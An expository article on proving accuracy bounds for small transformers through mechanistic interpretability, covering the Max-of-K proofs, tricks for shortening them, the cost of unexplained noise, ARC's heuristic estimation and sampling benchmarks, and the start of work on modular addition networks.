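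Gross and colleagues say that the convexity theorems apply to other tasks in which a network must retrieve one element of its input. Someone still has to work out the cases and the argument for each new kind of network, and *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* identifies this manual work as the main bottleneck for larger models. The cubic proof is also limited by the computation it needs, since it goes through every combination of three tokens, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 125 trillion of them. A proof that avoids this has to use facts that the cubic proof ignores, starting with the nearly rank-one form of the score table.

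## Shortening the proof further and what it costs

To shorten the cubic proof further, Gross and colleagues again chose the proof's length first. They limited the program to about as many steps as there are pairs of numbers, times a small factor for the length of the sequence. The program then can't loop over triples of numbers, or do 64 steps of work for each of the 4,096 pairs, which would take just as many steps.

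Each of the network's five tables has only two indices, so each fits this budget by itself. Combining them is difficult because whether the network answers correctly depends on the largest number, the last number, the other numbers and the wrong answer under consideration, and these appear in different tables. Gross told Filan that he could use the same budget for different splits at different points in the calculation. For example, the program can go through pairs of last and attended numbers to bound the attention, and pairs of attended number and answer to bound what the head copies. It then has to combine the results without going back to triples, and every shortcut for doing so loosens the bound.

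### One test for all the smaller numbers

When the largest number is 40, the cubic proof tests 40 possible third numbers one at a time. The sub-cubic proofs test them together. The program reads a gap *g* from a table and considers all sequences whose other numbers are at least *g* below the largest. If *g* is 3, the smaller numbers can be anything from 0 to 37. One successful test then covers 38³ = 54,872 of the 64,000 sequences that end in 40 and have three smaller numbers before it. The rest contain a 38 or a 39, so the test doesn't cover them and the program counts them as wrong.

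The test uses a smaller number that need not exist. It draws as much attention as the most attractive number from 0 to 37 and does as much harm as the most harmful one, even if these are different numbers. The program certifies the case if

$$\alpha L \;>\; (1-\alpha)\,H + S + W$$

Here *α* is the smallest share of attention that the largest number can receive, and *L* is the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one when the head attends only to the largest number. *H* is the most that a wrong answer can gain when the head attends to a smaller number. *S* is the most a wrong answer can gain from the direct path, and *W* is the most it can gain from position.

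In place of the exact *H*, the program uses the difference between the highest and lowest logit in each row of the copying table. This amounts to a pessimistic assumption that the right answer has the lowest logit in the row and a wrong answer the highest. The program computes this difference only once per row, whereas computing *H* exactly would require checking every smaller number against every largest number and every wrong answer.

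In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, *L* is at least 7 for about 96% of sequences, and a typical row spans about 43. Suppose *L* is 7 and *H* is 43, and we ignore *S* and *W*. If three smaller numbers are at a distance *g* from the largest, each gets 1/3.44<sup>*g*</sup> of the attention that the largest gets, so the test succeeds if 7 is greater than 3 × 43/3.44<sup>*g*</sup>. That expression is about 37 for a gap of 1, 10.9 for a gap of 2 and 3.2 for a gap of 3, so the program needs a gap of at least 3. The gaps they found are typically between 1 and 5.

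The table has a separate gap for each combination of largest number, last number and count of smaller numbers. The simplest search for good gaps takes longer than the brute-force proof, but only the checking counts toward the proof's length. Poorly chosen gaps lower the bound but don't make it false. For four numbers, this proof has at most 6,301 cases, compared with 178,816 in the cubic proof.

Unlike the cubic proof, this step relies on attention rising with size. Grouping the numbers from 0 to 37 makes sense only if they all draw much less attention than 40. If attention followed some arbitrary order instead, the group would probably include a number that draws a lot of it, and the test would fail. The slides from the Topos Institute describe this as attention dominating the OV circuit. Numbers a few steps below the largest get so little attention that it hardly matters what the head would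 copy from them.

### The mean+diff trick

For each combination of largest number, last number and wrong answer, the program also has to add an entry from the copying table to one from the direct path, which makes 64³ sums. It is faster to find the most harmful direct-path entry for each answer first, across all last numbers, and then add it to the copying entries. Each of these two stages takes about 4,096 steps. In the test above, Gross and colleagues simplify this further by letting *S* cover the full spread of a direct-path row, so the program no longer tracks which answer the direct path favours.

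Taking worst cases separately can lose a great deal when two terms depend on the same variable. Suppose we want the smallest value of *f*(*x*, *y*) + *g*(*y*, *z*), where *y* can be 1 or 2 and *g* varies by 0.1 in either direction as *z* changes:

| | *y* = 1 | *y* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *f* | 0 | 10 |
| *g* | 9.9 to 10.1 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| smallest *f* + *g* | 9.9 | 9.9 |

The true minimum is 9.9. If we minimise the terms separately, we get 0 for *f* and −0.1 for *g*, so the bound is −0.1. This is valid but far too low, because it uses *y* = 1 for one term and *y* = 2 for the other.

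What Gross and colleagues call the mean+diff trick avoids most of this loss. It splits *g* into its average over *z*, written *ḡ*(*y*), and a remainder:

$$\min_{x,y,z}\,(f+g) \;\ge\; \min_{x,y}\big[f(x,y)+\bar g(y)\big] + \min_{y,z}\big[g(y,z)-\bar g(y)\big]$$

In the example, *ḡ* is 10 for *y* = 1 and 0 for *y* = 2, so *f* + *ḡ* is 10 in both columns. The remainder is at least −0.1, so the program gets a bound of 9.9, the true minimum, still without examining *x*, *y* and *z* together.

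The inequality always holds, but it helps only if *g* depends mainly on the shared variable. Suppose *f* is always 0, and *g* is 0 or 10 (depending on *z*) when *y* = 1 and always 0 when *y* = 2. Separate minimisation then gives the correct answer, 0, while the trick gives −5. Someone has to know, or find out by trying, which quantities vary little along which axis.

In the Max-of-K networks, the shared variable is the wrong answer. The direct path hardly depends on the last number, so the program adds the average of the path's rows to the copying entries, one answer at a time, before it looks for the worst answer. *S* then has to cover only the remainder. The program treats the attention share the same way, since that share also hardly depends on the last number. The trick raises the average bound for the 151 four-number networks from 34.9% to 70.2%.

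The trick raises the bound less for longer sequences. At K = 10 the bound goes from 53.9% to 67.4%, but at K = 20 only from 48.6% to 56.1%. The trick also works with summaries other than the average, such as the leading component of a singular value decomposition.

### Avoiding the matrix products

So far the program still computes every table in full. The score table EQKE is a product of four matrices, and multiplying them out takes a number of operations that grows as *v*²*d*. Filan asked what was wrong with that, since it takes far less computation than running the network on every input. Gross agreed that it isn't bad in itself, even with a vocabulary of 50,000. He was concerned about networks with nonlinear steps between the matrices, which make it impossible to simply multiply the matrices together. A proof about such a network has to consider all the ways the nonlinear steps might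 interact. Avoiding the product in a simple network is partly practice for these harder cases.

Because EQKE is close to rank one, the program can compute the rank-one part exactly and bound the remainder. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the program only has to bound how far apart two entries in the same row of the remainder can be. It then subtracts this bound from the largest number's score advantage. Increasing a number by one raises its score by 1.236, so a bound of 1.236 has the same effect on the attention as moving the other numbers one step closer to the largest.

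The largest singular value of the error matrix gives one such bound. Multiplying the matrix by a vector with one 1, one −1 and zeros elsewhere gives the difference between two entries in each row. This vector has length √2, so the difference is at most √2 times the largest singular value. With this bound alone, the proof establishes an accuracy of only 28.4%.

Gross and colleagues improved on this in two ways. First, they removed more structure before bounding anything. They split each of the two outer matrices into three parts (two rank-one parts and a remainder) and each of the two inner matrices into two parts. Multiplying out gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 products. Of these, 35 have rank one and take little compute to evaluate exactly, so only the product of the four remainders needs a bound.

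They then bounded that product with what they call the max row-diff trick. For two matrices *A* and *B*, it states that

$$\max_{r,i,j}\big[(AB)_{r,i}-(AB)_{r,j}\big] \;\le\; \max_r \sum_k |A_{r,k}|\,\max_{i,j}\big(B_{k,i}-B_{k,j}\big)$$

Each row of *AB* is a weighted sum of the rows of *B*, so its spread can't exceed the sum of their spreads, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. For example, take a row of *A* equal to (2, 1), and let the rows of *B* be (3, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Their spreads are 3 and 2, so the bound is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. The product is (6, 2, 3), whose actual spread is 4. The bound is too high because the largest and smallest entries of the two rows are in different columns.

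The program can compute the spread of each row of *B* once and reuse it for every row of *A*. For the direct path, which multiplies a 64-by-32 matrix by a 32-by-64 matrix, this takes a few thousand operations, whereas computing the full product takes 131,072 multiplications.

With a product of four matrices, the program can multiply some of them together until two are left and then use the trick once, which takes computation that grows as *vd*². Or it can apply the trick repeatedly and never multiply two matrices. The computation then grows only as *vd*, in proportion to the number of entries in the embedding matrix. The proofs that Gross and colleagues call quadratic use this second method. It gives a much looser bound, because the slack builds up from one matrix to the next.

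Gross and colleagues think the low-rank step is the first place where the proof contains something like an explanation of how the network attends to the largest number. Before that step, the proofs used facts such as which quantities vary more along which axis. Gross told Filan that even the proof with this step doesn't use the fact that scores rise in nearly equal steps. According to the paper, one can't expect an automated search for compact proofs to turn up such regularities, because proofs of this length don't require them.

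### What each saving costs

The table gives the average bound for the four-number networks. The second and third columns show how the computation needed to handle the attention scores and the direct path grows. The fifth column gives the bound when the proof uses only the singular value decomposition to control the error.

| Strategy | Attention | Direct path | Bound | Singular values only | Operations |
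|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-cubic | *v*²*d* | *v*²*d* | 70.2% | – | 2²¹ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | *v*²*d* | *v*²*d* | 34.9% | – | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention | *vd*² | *v*²*d* | 67.5% | 28.4% | 2²² |
| Low-rank direct path | *v*²*d* | *vd* | 63.3% | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | *vd*² | *vd* | 61.0% | 0.0003% | 2²¹ |
| Quadratic attention | *vd* | *v*²*d* | 31.6% | – | 2²¹ |
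| Quadratic attention and direct path | *vd* | *vd* | 28.3% | – | 2²¹ |

The first version of the paper gave 83.2% for the sub-cubic proof with mean+diff and 75.8% without it.

The first sub-cubic proof takes about a sixteenth of the operations of the cubic proof, but the bound falls from 95.3% to 70.2%. Gross and colleagues estimate that relying on gaps leaves out about 6.9% of sequences for the network they studied most closely, but their low-rank attention proof certifies only 78.4% of sequences for that network. So most of the loss probably comes from taking worst cases separately. They sketch ways to recover some of the loss, such as treating the numbers inside the gap separately, but didn't implement these.

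A bound of 0.0003% corresponds to about 57 of the 16.8 million sequences. These are probably sequences that repeat one number four times. There are 64 such sequences, and the copying table is unreliable for roughly the seven smallest numbers, which would leave 57. Running the network 57 times could prove the same bound.

After the first sub-cubic proof, the operation counts barely change, and the proof using low-rank attention takes slightly more operations. The networks are too small for the savings to show. With *v* = 64 and *d* = 32, *vd*² is half of *v*²*d*, and checking a decomposition takes enough extra work to cancel that saving. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and vectors of length 1,000, *v*²*d* would be 2.5 trillion, *vd*² 50 billion and *vd* 50 million. The argument for the shorter proofs therefore depends on how their operation counts grow with network size, since in these experiments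 they give a weaker bound for nearly the same number of operations.

The sub-cubic proof takes fewer operations than the cubic proof at this size, and the saving grows with the vocabulary. For ten numbers between 0 and 63, the operation count falls from 2²⁸ to 2²³. For ten numbers between 0 and 127, it falls from 2³¹ to 2²⁴, while the bound drops from 88.2% to 62.2%.

### The 102 strategies and the frontier

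Gross and colleagues report 102 proof strategies. Two of them are the brute-force and cubic proofs, and the other 100 come from combining a few options in every possible way:

- **Attention error (10 options).** Two compute the full table, five cost *vd*² and three use the recursive form of the max row-diff trick.
- **Direct path (5 options).** Two compute the full table, and three use the max row-diff trick, either alone or after subtracting a summary such as the average row.
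- **Final combination (2 options).** The program either uses the mean+diff trick when it puts the parts together or does without it.

This gives 10 × 5 × 2 = 100 sub-cubic strategies. They are variations on one argument, and some are included only for comparison. For instance, one of the direct-path options applies the largest spread found in any row to every row, so it can never do better than the option that treats each row separately.

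Gross and colleagues ran every strategy on all 151 networks and plotted tightness against the number of operations. The cubic proof takes far fewer operations than brute force, and its bound is only slightly looser. The sub-cubic proofs form a nearly vertical band around 2²¹ and 2²² operations, with bounds from almost nothing to about 70%. Going by the rounded operation counts in the table, only brute force, the cubic proof and the first sub-cubic proof are on the frontier, meaning that no other proof beats them on both length and tightness.

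All the useful proofs are far above the straight line, which shows the accuracy that can be proved by running the network on individual inputs, without understanding it. Each run takes roughly *vkd* operations, so 2²¹ operations are enough for about 256 runs, which would prove an accuracy of less than 0.002%. The loosest quadratic proof in the table establishes 28.3%.

On this frontier, proofs that use more of the network's structure often have worse bounds, which the Topos Institute slides present as a puzzle. Gross and colleagues answer that a shorter proof compresses the network's behaviour more, and compression usually loses something. Testing whether structure helps therefore requires comparing proofs of similar length. The mean+diff trick doubles the bound with almost no extra computation, and it relies on the researchers' knowledge that the last number has little influence. The jump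 from 28.4% to 67.5% for low-rank attention is weaker evidence that structure helps, because it comes partly from the max row-diff trick, which is linear algebra that holds for any matrices.

### Why the OV circuit resisted shortening

Every strategy in the table still multiplies out the copying table, EVOU, in full. Gross and colleagues found no cheaper way to bound it.

A rank-one approximation can't work for the copying table. Every row of a rank-one table is a multiple of the same list of numbers, so the row's largest entry falls in one of only two columns, depending on whether the multiple is positive or negative. Copying 64 different numbers requires the largest entry to be in a different column for each number. The max row-diff trick doesn't help either, because it shows that the entries in a row are close together. That is useful when the row is an error that ought to be small, but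 here the differences matter because the proof has to establish which entry is largest.

The table has some structure that a proof might use. Its rank is at most 32, because the network's vectors have length 32, yet it copies nearly all of the 64 numbers correctly. Copying can work with a much lower rank. Suppose 64 points are spaced evenly around a circle, and each table entry is the dot product of two of them. The table then has rank two, and the largest entry in every row is on the diagonal, because each point is most similar to itself. A proof that used the points' order around the circle would only have to compare each point with its two neighbours, so the number of comparisons would grow with *v* instead of *v*².

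Nobody had found an arrangement this simple in the trained networks. Gross and colleagues attributed their failure to shorten this part partly to not understanding how the table copies at low rank. They thought shortening it would require a more elaborate check of a convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains a set of points. A number is copied correctly if its output vector lies further in a certain direction than all the others, which makes that vector a corner of the shape. Gross's slides from February 2024 listed such a proof as work in progress, and the final version of the paper still describes the analysis as under way.

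The whole proof takes on the order of *v*²*d* operations as long as this part does. Low-rank methods avoid a computation of that size for the score table and the direct path, which leaves one large matrix product instead of three. For a large vocabulary, they can therefore make the proof at most about three times shorter.

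## Handling small errors that no one can explain

The quadratic proofs avoid multiplying the attention matrices together, which lowers their bound by more than half. For the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the bound is 63.5% if the program multiplies some of these matrices and 29.3% if it multiplies none. The difference comes from what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise, the small terms that remain in the attention scores after the program removes the structure they found. The noise has almost no effect on the network's answers, but nobody has a short argument that shows this.

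### Small entries and large bounds

Removing the leading rank-one parts of the four matrices behind the score table (the embedding on each side, *Q* and *K*) leaves a product of four remainders. The entries of each remainder roughly follow a bell curve, as random numbers might. The proof must bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of this product.

In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this spread is 1.85, but computing it requires multiplying the four remainders. The table shows the bounds they obtained in other ways. The last column converts each figure into steps between neighbouring numbers by dividing it by √32, as the attention head does, and then by 1.236, the average rise in score when a number increases by one.

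| Method | Spread | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything (true value) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Max row-diff trick, after removing two leading parts from every matrix | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Max row-diff trick, used once | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular values of the four remainders, multiplied | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick, used repeatedly | 97 | 14 |
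| Frobenius norms of the four remainders, multiplied | 2,732 | 391 |

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It takes very little computation, but the resulting bound is useless because it allows the noise to outweigh a difference of 391 steps, when the numbers only go up to 63.

A bound of 97 also greatly weakens the proof. The proof must assume that the noise could cancel a lead of 14 steps, and the program usually needs a gap of about 3 steps anyway. The proof can therefore certify little beyond the sequences whose largest number exceeds all the others by at least 17. About 30% of all sequences do, which is close to the 29.3% that the proof establishes.

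### Worst-case and typical errors

A simplified example shows why the bounds are so far above the true value. Each entry in a product of four matrices is a sum over three indices. If each index runs from 1 to 32, the sum has 32³ = 32,768 terms, and each term multiplies four entries together. Suppose every entry is either 0.1 or −0.1, so that every term is 0.0001 or −0.0001. If all the terms have the same sign, the total is

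$$32{,}768 \times 0.0001 \approx 3.3$$

If the signs are random, most of the terms cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows only with the square root of the number of terms:

$$\sqrt{32{,}768} \times 0.0001 \approx 0.018$$

The worst case, 3.3, is 181 times the typical one. A proof based only on the size of the entries has to use the worst case, because the signs could all agree.

The real remainders behave much like random matrices. The product of their four Frobenius norms is 1,932. If their entries were independent random numbers, we would expect the norm of the matrices' product to be about 11, which is smaller by the same factor of 181. The actual norm is about 12.

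Singular values give a better bound because they account for some of the cancellation within each matrix, but they don't show how the matrices fit together. The figure of 43 would be right only if each matrix mapped the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next matrix stretches most. Two random directions in a 32-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so this alignment is unlikely to happen by chance. Ruling it out takes computation, and the obvious way is to multiply the matrices.

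The problem gets worse as networks grow. With vectors of length 1,000 instead of 32, the ratio for four matrices would be about 32,000 instead of 181, and each additional matrix would multiply it by about 32. Gross told Filan that he expected bounds for language models to deteriorate very quickly as errors pass through the layers. Gross and colleagues speculate that in many cases there is no short, understandable explanation of why such errors don't compound. If they are right, further study of the network won't remove the problem.

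### Idle noise and interference

In his interview with Filan, Gross distinguished two sources of small errors. Some noise does nothing anywhere in the network. Other noise comes from circuits that do important work elsewhere but happen to slightly affect the computation under study. He thought the first kind was easier to handle because one can try to suppress it. Suppressing the second kind would damage the circuits that produce it.

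This kind of interference arises when a network stores many features in the same vector. A feature is a direction that stands for something, such as a topic or a part of speech. If the vectors have 1,000 dimensions and the features have random directions, two features typically overlap by about 0.03, where identical directions overlap by 1. A circuit that reads one feature also picks up about 0.03, positive or negative, from every other active feature. If 100 others are active, these contributions typically add up to about 0.3, which need not matter much. If they all had the same sign, they would add up to about 3 and be much larger than the signal from a feature of strength 1.

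The Max-of-K networks probably contain both kinds. Only the attention scores use *Q* and *K*, so the remainders of these two matrices seem to serve no purpose. The OV circuit, however, also uses the embedding to determine which number to copy. The embedding's remainder is noise for the attention scores, but it may contain information the network needs for copying.

### Removing the noise

One remedy is to fine-tune the network (train it a little further) to shrink the noise that serves no function until a proof can handle it. Gross told Filan he was advising projects that tried this, but he reported no results.

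For the Max-of-K networks, the bound is proportional to the size of each remainder, so halving the remainders of both *Q* and *K* would divide it by four. Making both about seven times smaller would bring the bound down from 97 to 1.85, which is the current true spread. Fine-tuning may not be necessary. Gross thought that keeping only the rank-one part of the score table improved the network's performance, so one could try deleting the rest. Either way, the proof would apply only to the altered network, so anyone who wants the guarantee would have to use that version.

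To deal with interference, Gross suggested choosing directions systematically instead of relying on chance to make them nearly perpendicular. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular, but confirming this for a given set requires comparing every pair. Gross said that a faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless the directions had been chosen systematically.

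Mathematicians know constructions that do this. For example, let *a* and *b* each run from 0 to 30, and give each pair the vector whose entries are

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{31}}\, e^{2\pi i (a x^2 + b x)/31}, \qquad x = 0, 1, \dots, 30$$

This produces 961 vectors in only 31 dimensions, and a general theorem shows that no two of them overlap by more than 1/√31, or about 0.18. A verifier only has to check that the roughly 30,000 entries match the formula, rather than compute about 460,000 dot products to compare all pairs. A trained network won't arrange its features this way by itself, though, and Gross suggested this approach but had not tested it. He imagined that one could "shuffle the network around" so that things that happen to work on average would work systematically.

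### Sampling the noise or replacing it

To reduce computation, Filan proposed computing only a random selection of entries in the product and checking whether they are small. One can compute an entry by multiplying a single row of the first matrix by each of the other matrices in turn. For the Max-of-K networks, this takes about 2,100 multiplications per entry and avoids multiplying the two middle matrices in full, which Filan worried might be necessary to find even one entry.

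If we check 300 random entries and all of them are small, we can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the table's 4,096 entries are large. About 40 entries could still be large. Sampling therefore limits the number of large entries but not the size of the largest, which the proofs use. A proof based on sampling would need to count how many sequences the unseen large entries could affect.

Gross called this a great approach and said he was looking for someone to work on it with him, but he had not worked out the details. The main complication he saw was that several paths through a network share the same matrices. If you sample the errors on each path and want to combine the results, you have to decide whether to reuse the samples and whether the errors are independent. He thought even the most naive method might work.

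Gross and colleagues tested whether the noise behaves like random numbers. They replaced the entries of all four remainders with random values, computed the spread of the product, and repeated this 100 times. The spread averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Shuffling the real entries gave almost the same result as drawing new ones from a bell curve. The real spread of 1.85 is about four standard deviations higher, so the noise has some structure.

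"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" reports that the errors tend to be larger for larger numbers. It suggests that training reduced these errors less because they do less harm, since a large maximum is usually further from the next largest number in the sequence. The average gap is about 15 when the largest number is 60, but only about 2 when it is 8.

Treating the noise as random underestimates the spread by about 30%, and an underestimate is the more dangerous kind of error. But the bounds that avoid multiplying any matrices are between about 23 and 1,500 times too high, so assuming the noise is random gives a much better estimate of its size.

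### Assuming no structure until someone finds it

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) concludes that proof is too strict a standard for large networks. It argues that the underlying difficulty is proving that something has no structure, which is hard throughout mathematics. One of its examples is the digits of π, which appear to be evenly distributed, though nobody had proved this when ARC wrote its post in 2024. We can still expect it to be true, because if we know of no pattern in the digits, our best guess is that each of the ten digits is equally common.

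ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way. A heuristic explanation gives a best guess based on the structure people have pointed out, treating the parts of the network as unrelated by default. If someone points out more structure, the guess changes. ARC hopes to reach reliable conclusions by searching thoroughly for structure, whereas a proof would have to allow for every structure that could exist.

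A small example from ARC shows how an estimate changes. A logical circuit takes eight inputs, each true or false, and has two halves whose results go into a final OR gate. We want to know how often it outputs "true":

- If we know only that the last gate is an OR, we treat its two inputs as independent coin flips. At least one of them is true 75% of the time.
- We then notice that the NOT gates in the two halves follow a related pattern. This makes the two results slightly more likely to differ, which raises the estimate to 78.1%.
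- Finally, we notice that each AND gate in one half corresponds to an OR gate in the other. Together with the pattern of NOT gates, this means that one half always gives the opposite result to the other, so the answer is 100%.

The last step is also a proof. The first two estimates are too low, but they were reasonable given what we knew. (ARC also has a way to score such explanations, called surprise accounting.)

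Interpretability researchers already reason like this. In one image network, a curve-detecting neuron feeds into another curve detector in a later layer, and researchers take this connection to explain what the later neuron does. To prove it, they would have to show that no other neuron cancels the signal, but in practice they assume that none does until someone finds one.

A draft by Gabriel Wu at ARC applies the method to a Max-of-K network. The estimate roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the error terms instead of bounding them. ARC reports that the estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds are, though its post doesn't give the figures.

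That comparison needs some care, because a proved bound is guaranteed to hold and an estimate is not. A bound of 95% on a network with 99.9% accuracy is loose but true. An estimate of 99.9% could have been too high or too low, and the calculation would not have revealed the error. A mistaken explanation can therefore make an estimate false, but it can only weaken a proved bound. The risk is greatest if someone has deliberately hidden structure in a network, since the estimation method assumes that structure is absent until someone finds it.

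### Proofs for some parts and estimates for the rest

Gross told Filan that one could see heuristic arguments as part of a hybrid approach, in which one proves as much as possible about the structured parts of the network and then uses estimates or sampling for the parts that seem random. He stressed that this was his own view, not ARC's.

In the Max-of-K networks, the program would still compute the rank-one parts of the attention scores exactly, but it would estimate the spread of the remaining noise. The random replacements give an estimate of 1.31. Adding four standard deviations, a safety margin most people would consider generous, raises it to 1.83, but the true value is 1.85. The claim about the noise would therefore be false, though the resulting accuracy figure would probably still be correct, because so small a difference hardly affects the attention.

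The results from the earlier proofs also indicate how much a hybrid could gain. With the exact attention scores, the sub-cubic proof gives an average lower bound on accuracy of 70.2% across the 151 networks. When the program bounds the attention noise without multiplying matrices, this falls to 31.6%. A good estimate of the noise could recover most of that difference with little extra computation. The remaining gap to the true accuracy comes from the proof's other shortcuts, so structureless noise only partly explains why the shortest proofs of these networks are weak.

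### Competing with random sampling

Once we give up certainty, the obvious alternative is sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC made this its standard of comparison in *Competing with sampling* (2025). It now aims for methods that estimate a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation.

The main motivation is estimating the risk of rare disasters. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it meets three conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, all three hold for one input in 10¹⁸. Estimating this rate by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate the probability of each one separately and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs.

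ARC's central conjecture is the matching sampling principle. Choose an error tolerance *ε* and allow as much time as 1/*ε*² runs of the network would take. For every network, there should then be a short explanation that lets an estimator achieve

$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \;\le\; \varepsilon^2 \times \text{variance of the output}$$

If *ε* = 0.01, the estimator can take as long as 10,000 runs of the network, and its error must be at most a hundredth of the output's standard deviation. Sampling achieves this accuracy on average in the same time. The explanation can be about as long as the list of the network's weights, and no human needs to understand it.

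As it stands, the conjecture has a loophole because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input and requiring good estimates for random values of that input, because a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC doesn't define formally. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure instead of generalising from examples. Suppose the known structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs tested. Sampling would give an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would use 1 for only those 100 inputs and keep 0 for the others until there was a reason to expect 1 there too.

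ARC supports the conjecture with an intuition, not a proof, that any measurable deviation from the default guess must have a cause. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 49% of its inputs where we would expect 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect this difference. If the circuit's structure produces the difference, an explanation can describe that structure. If the difference is a coincidence, it can survive averaging only if the output depends on few distinct cases, such as the 1,024 settings of ten input bits, and the estimator can check those directly. By the end of 2025, ARC had algorithms that were competitive with sampling on several mathematical problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

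### Results for random networks

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, extended this to neural networks. They estimated the average output of multi-layer perceptrons with random, untrained weights over random inputs. Such networks consist entirely of the kind of noise that proofs cannot handle.

Their method follows the distribution of the activations from layer to layer without running the network, using quantities called cumulants. The first cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second are their variances and covariances. Higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, or bell curve. Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple, exact way. The method approximates the effect of the nonlinear step with a series and drops the later terms. For example,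 if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output after a ReLU is about 0.40. Tracking more orders of cumulants makes the method more accurate but takes more computation.

For networks of width *n* and a fixed number of layers, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/*ε*² to reach an error of about *ε*. Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/*ε*² if *ε* is small enough. The theorem covers polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used ReLUs. At width 256, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for networks with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for those with four. With eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide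 random MLPs*, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised the code.

The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues estimated how often an output neuron's value would exceed a threshold, using about as much computation as running the network 5,695 times. Sampling that many inputs reveals little about events that happen less than once in 5,695 inputs, but their method had a relative error below 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that.

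One of their experiments shows the risk of assuming too readily that everything is random. Even in a completely random network, the researchers had to work out which errors cancel and which don't. In a wide network, the covariance between two different neurons is small, so the method can safely drop terms that contain high powers of it. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which isn't small. When the researchers treated both cases alike, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

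The guarantee also differs from that of a compact proof, where the argument *Q* holds for every network with a given architecture. The theorem by Wu and colleagues is about the average error over random choices of weights, so it allows large errors on individual networks. It can therefore avoid worst-case assumptions, but it doesn't cover a network that someone has trained or designed.

Training creates structure that the method ignores. ARC explains that particular higher-order deviations from a bell curve can become much more important in a trained network, and the estimator would need information about which ones to track. ARC hopes to build up this information during training, with a small update after each step. Wu and colleagues suggest, as future work, treating the weights as a structured part that training has selected plus a random part, which resembles the division in Gross's hybrid.

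So far, most of the progress has been on random networks. ARC has launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, for better estimates on them. Trained networks remain difficult even when tiny. One model in *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of small trained models, has 432 parameters, about a twentieth as many as a Max-of-K network. ARC writes that matching sampling on this model would be "a major research breakthrough".

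## Proving bounds through a nonlinear layer: modular addition

The networks that find a maximum have no MLP, so the proofs about them did not have to handle a ReLU. ARC's estimates do handle ReLUs, but so far mostly in networks with random weights. Gross and colleagues left MLPs to future work. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (December 2024), by Yip, Agrawal and two colleagues, including Gross, took up the problem with small networks that add two numbers modulo 59.

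### Why a ReLU is hard to shorten

Applying a linear layer to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the outputs. This is why Gross and colleagues could split an attention-only network into tables for pairs of tokens. A ReLU doesn't have this property. For example, ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3, but ReLU(3 − 2) is 1. Each input's contribution depends on the other input, so a program can't compute each contribution once and then add them up.

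Proving bounds gets harder with depth. Yip and colleagues compare two stacks of *L* layers, each with an *m*-by-*m* matrix. If the layers are linear, the matrices multiply into one, so *m*² numbers describe the whole stack, but with a ReLU after each layer, all *Lm*² numbers can matter. Splitting the proof into cases by the signs of the ReLU inputs doesn't help much, because a layer of 512 ReLUs has 2⁵¹² conceivable sign combinations.

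Softmax is also nonlinear, but it only sets the weights of an average, which made the convexity argument possible. There is no equally simple way to bound the output of a layer of ReLUs.

### Adding on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers, *a* and *b*, and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number *p*. On a clock face, where *p* is 12, 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on this task with *p* = 113. They found that the embedding places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *ka*, where *k* is 2π/*p* times a whole number called the frequency. The network they studied most closely used five frequencies, each with its own circle. Its logit for a candidate answer *c* was close to a weighted sum of cos(*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over these frequencies. Each cosine is largest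 when *c* is the correct answer, so that answer gets the highest logit.

One frequency is rarely enough to separate the correct answer clearly from all the wrong ones. Yip and colleagues' main network uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. At frequency 12, an answer that is off by 5 scores 0.994, almost as much as the correct answer's 1, because 5 × 12 = 60 steps is nearly a full turn of 59 steps. But at frequency 18, the same wrong answer scores −0.99.

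To get from *a* and *b* to their sum, the network needs a nonlinear step. Nanda and colleagues described a method, later named the "clock", that multiplies the coordinates of the two points to add their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that networks with constant attention tend to use another method, the "pizza", which starts by averaging the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and doubling that angle gives 6. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, and doubling gives 18, which is also 6. The MLP therefore has to double an angle. In symbols, the midpoint is

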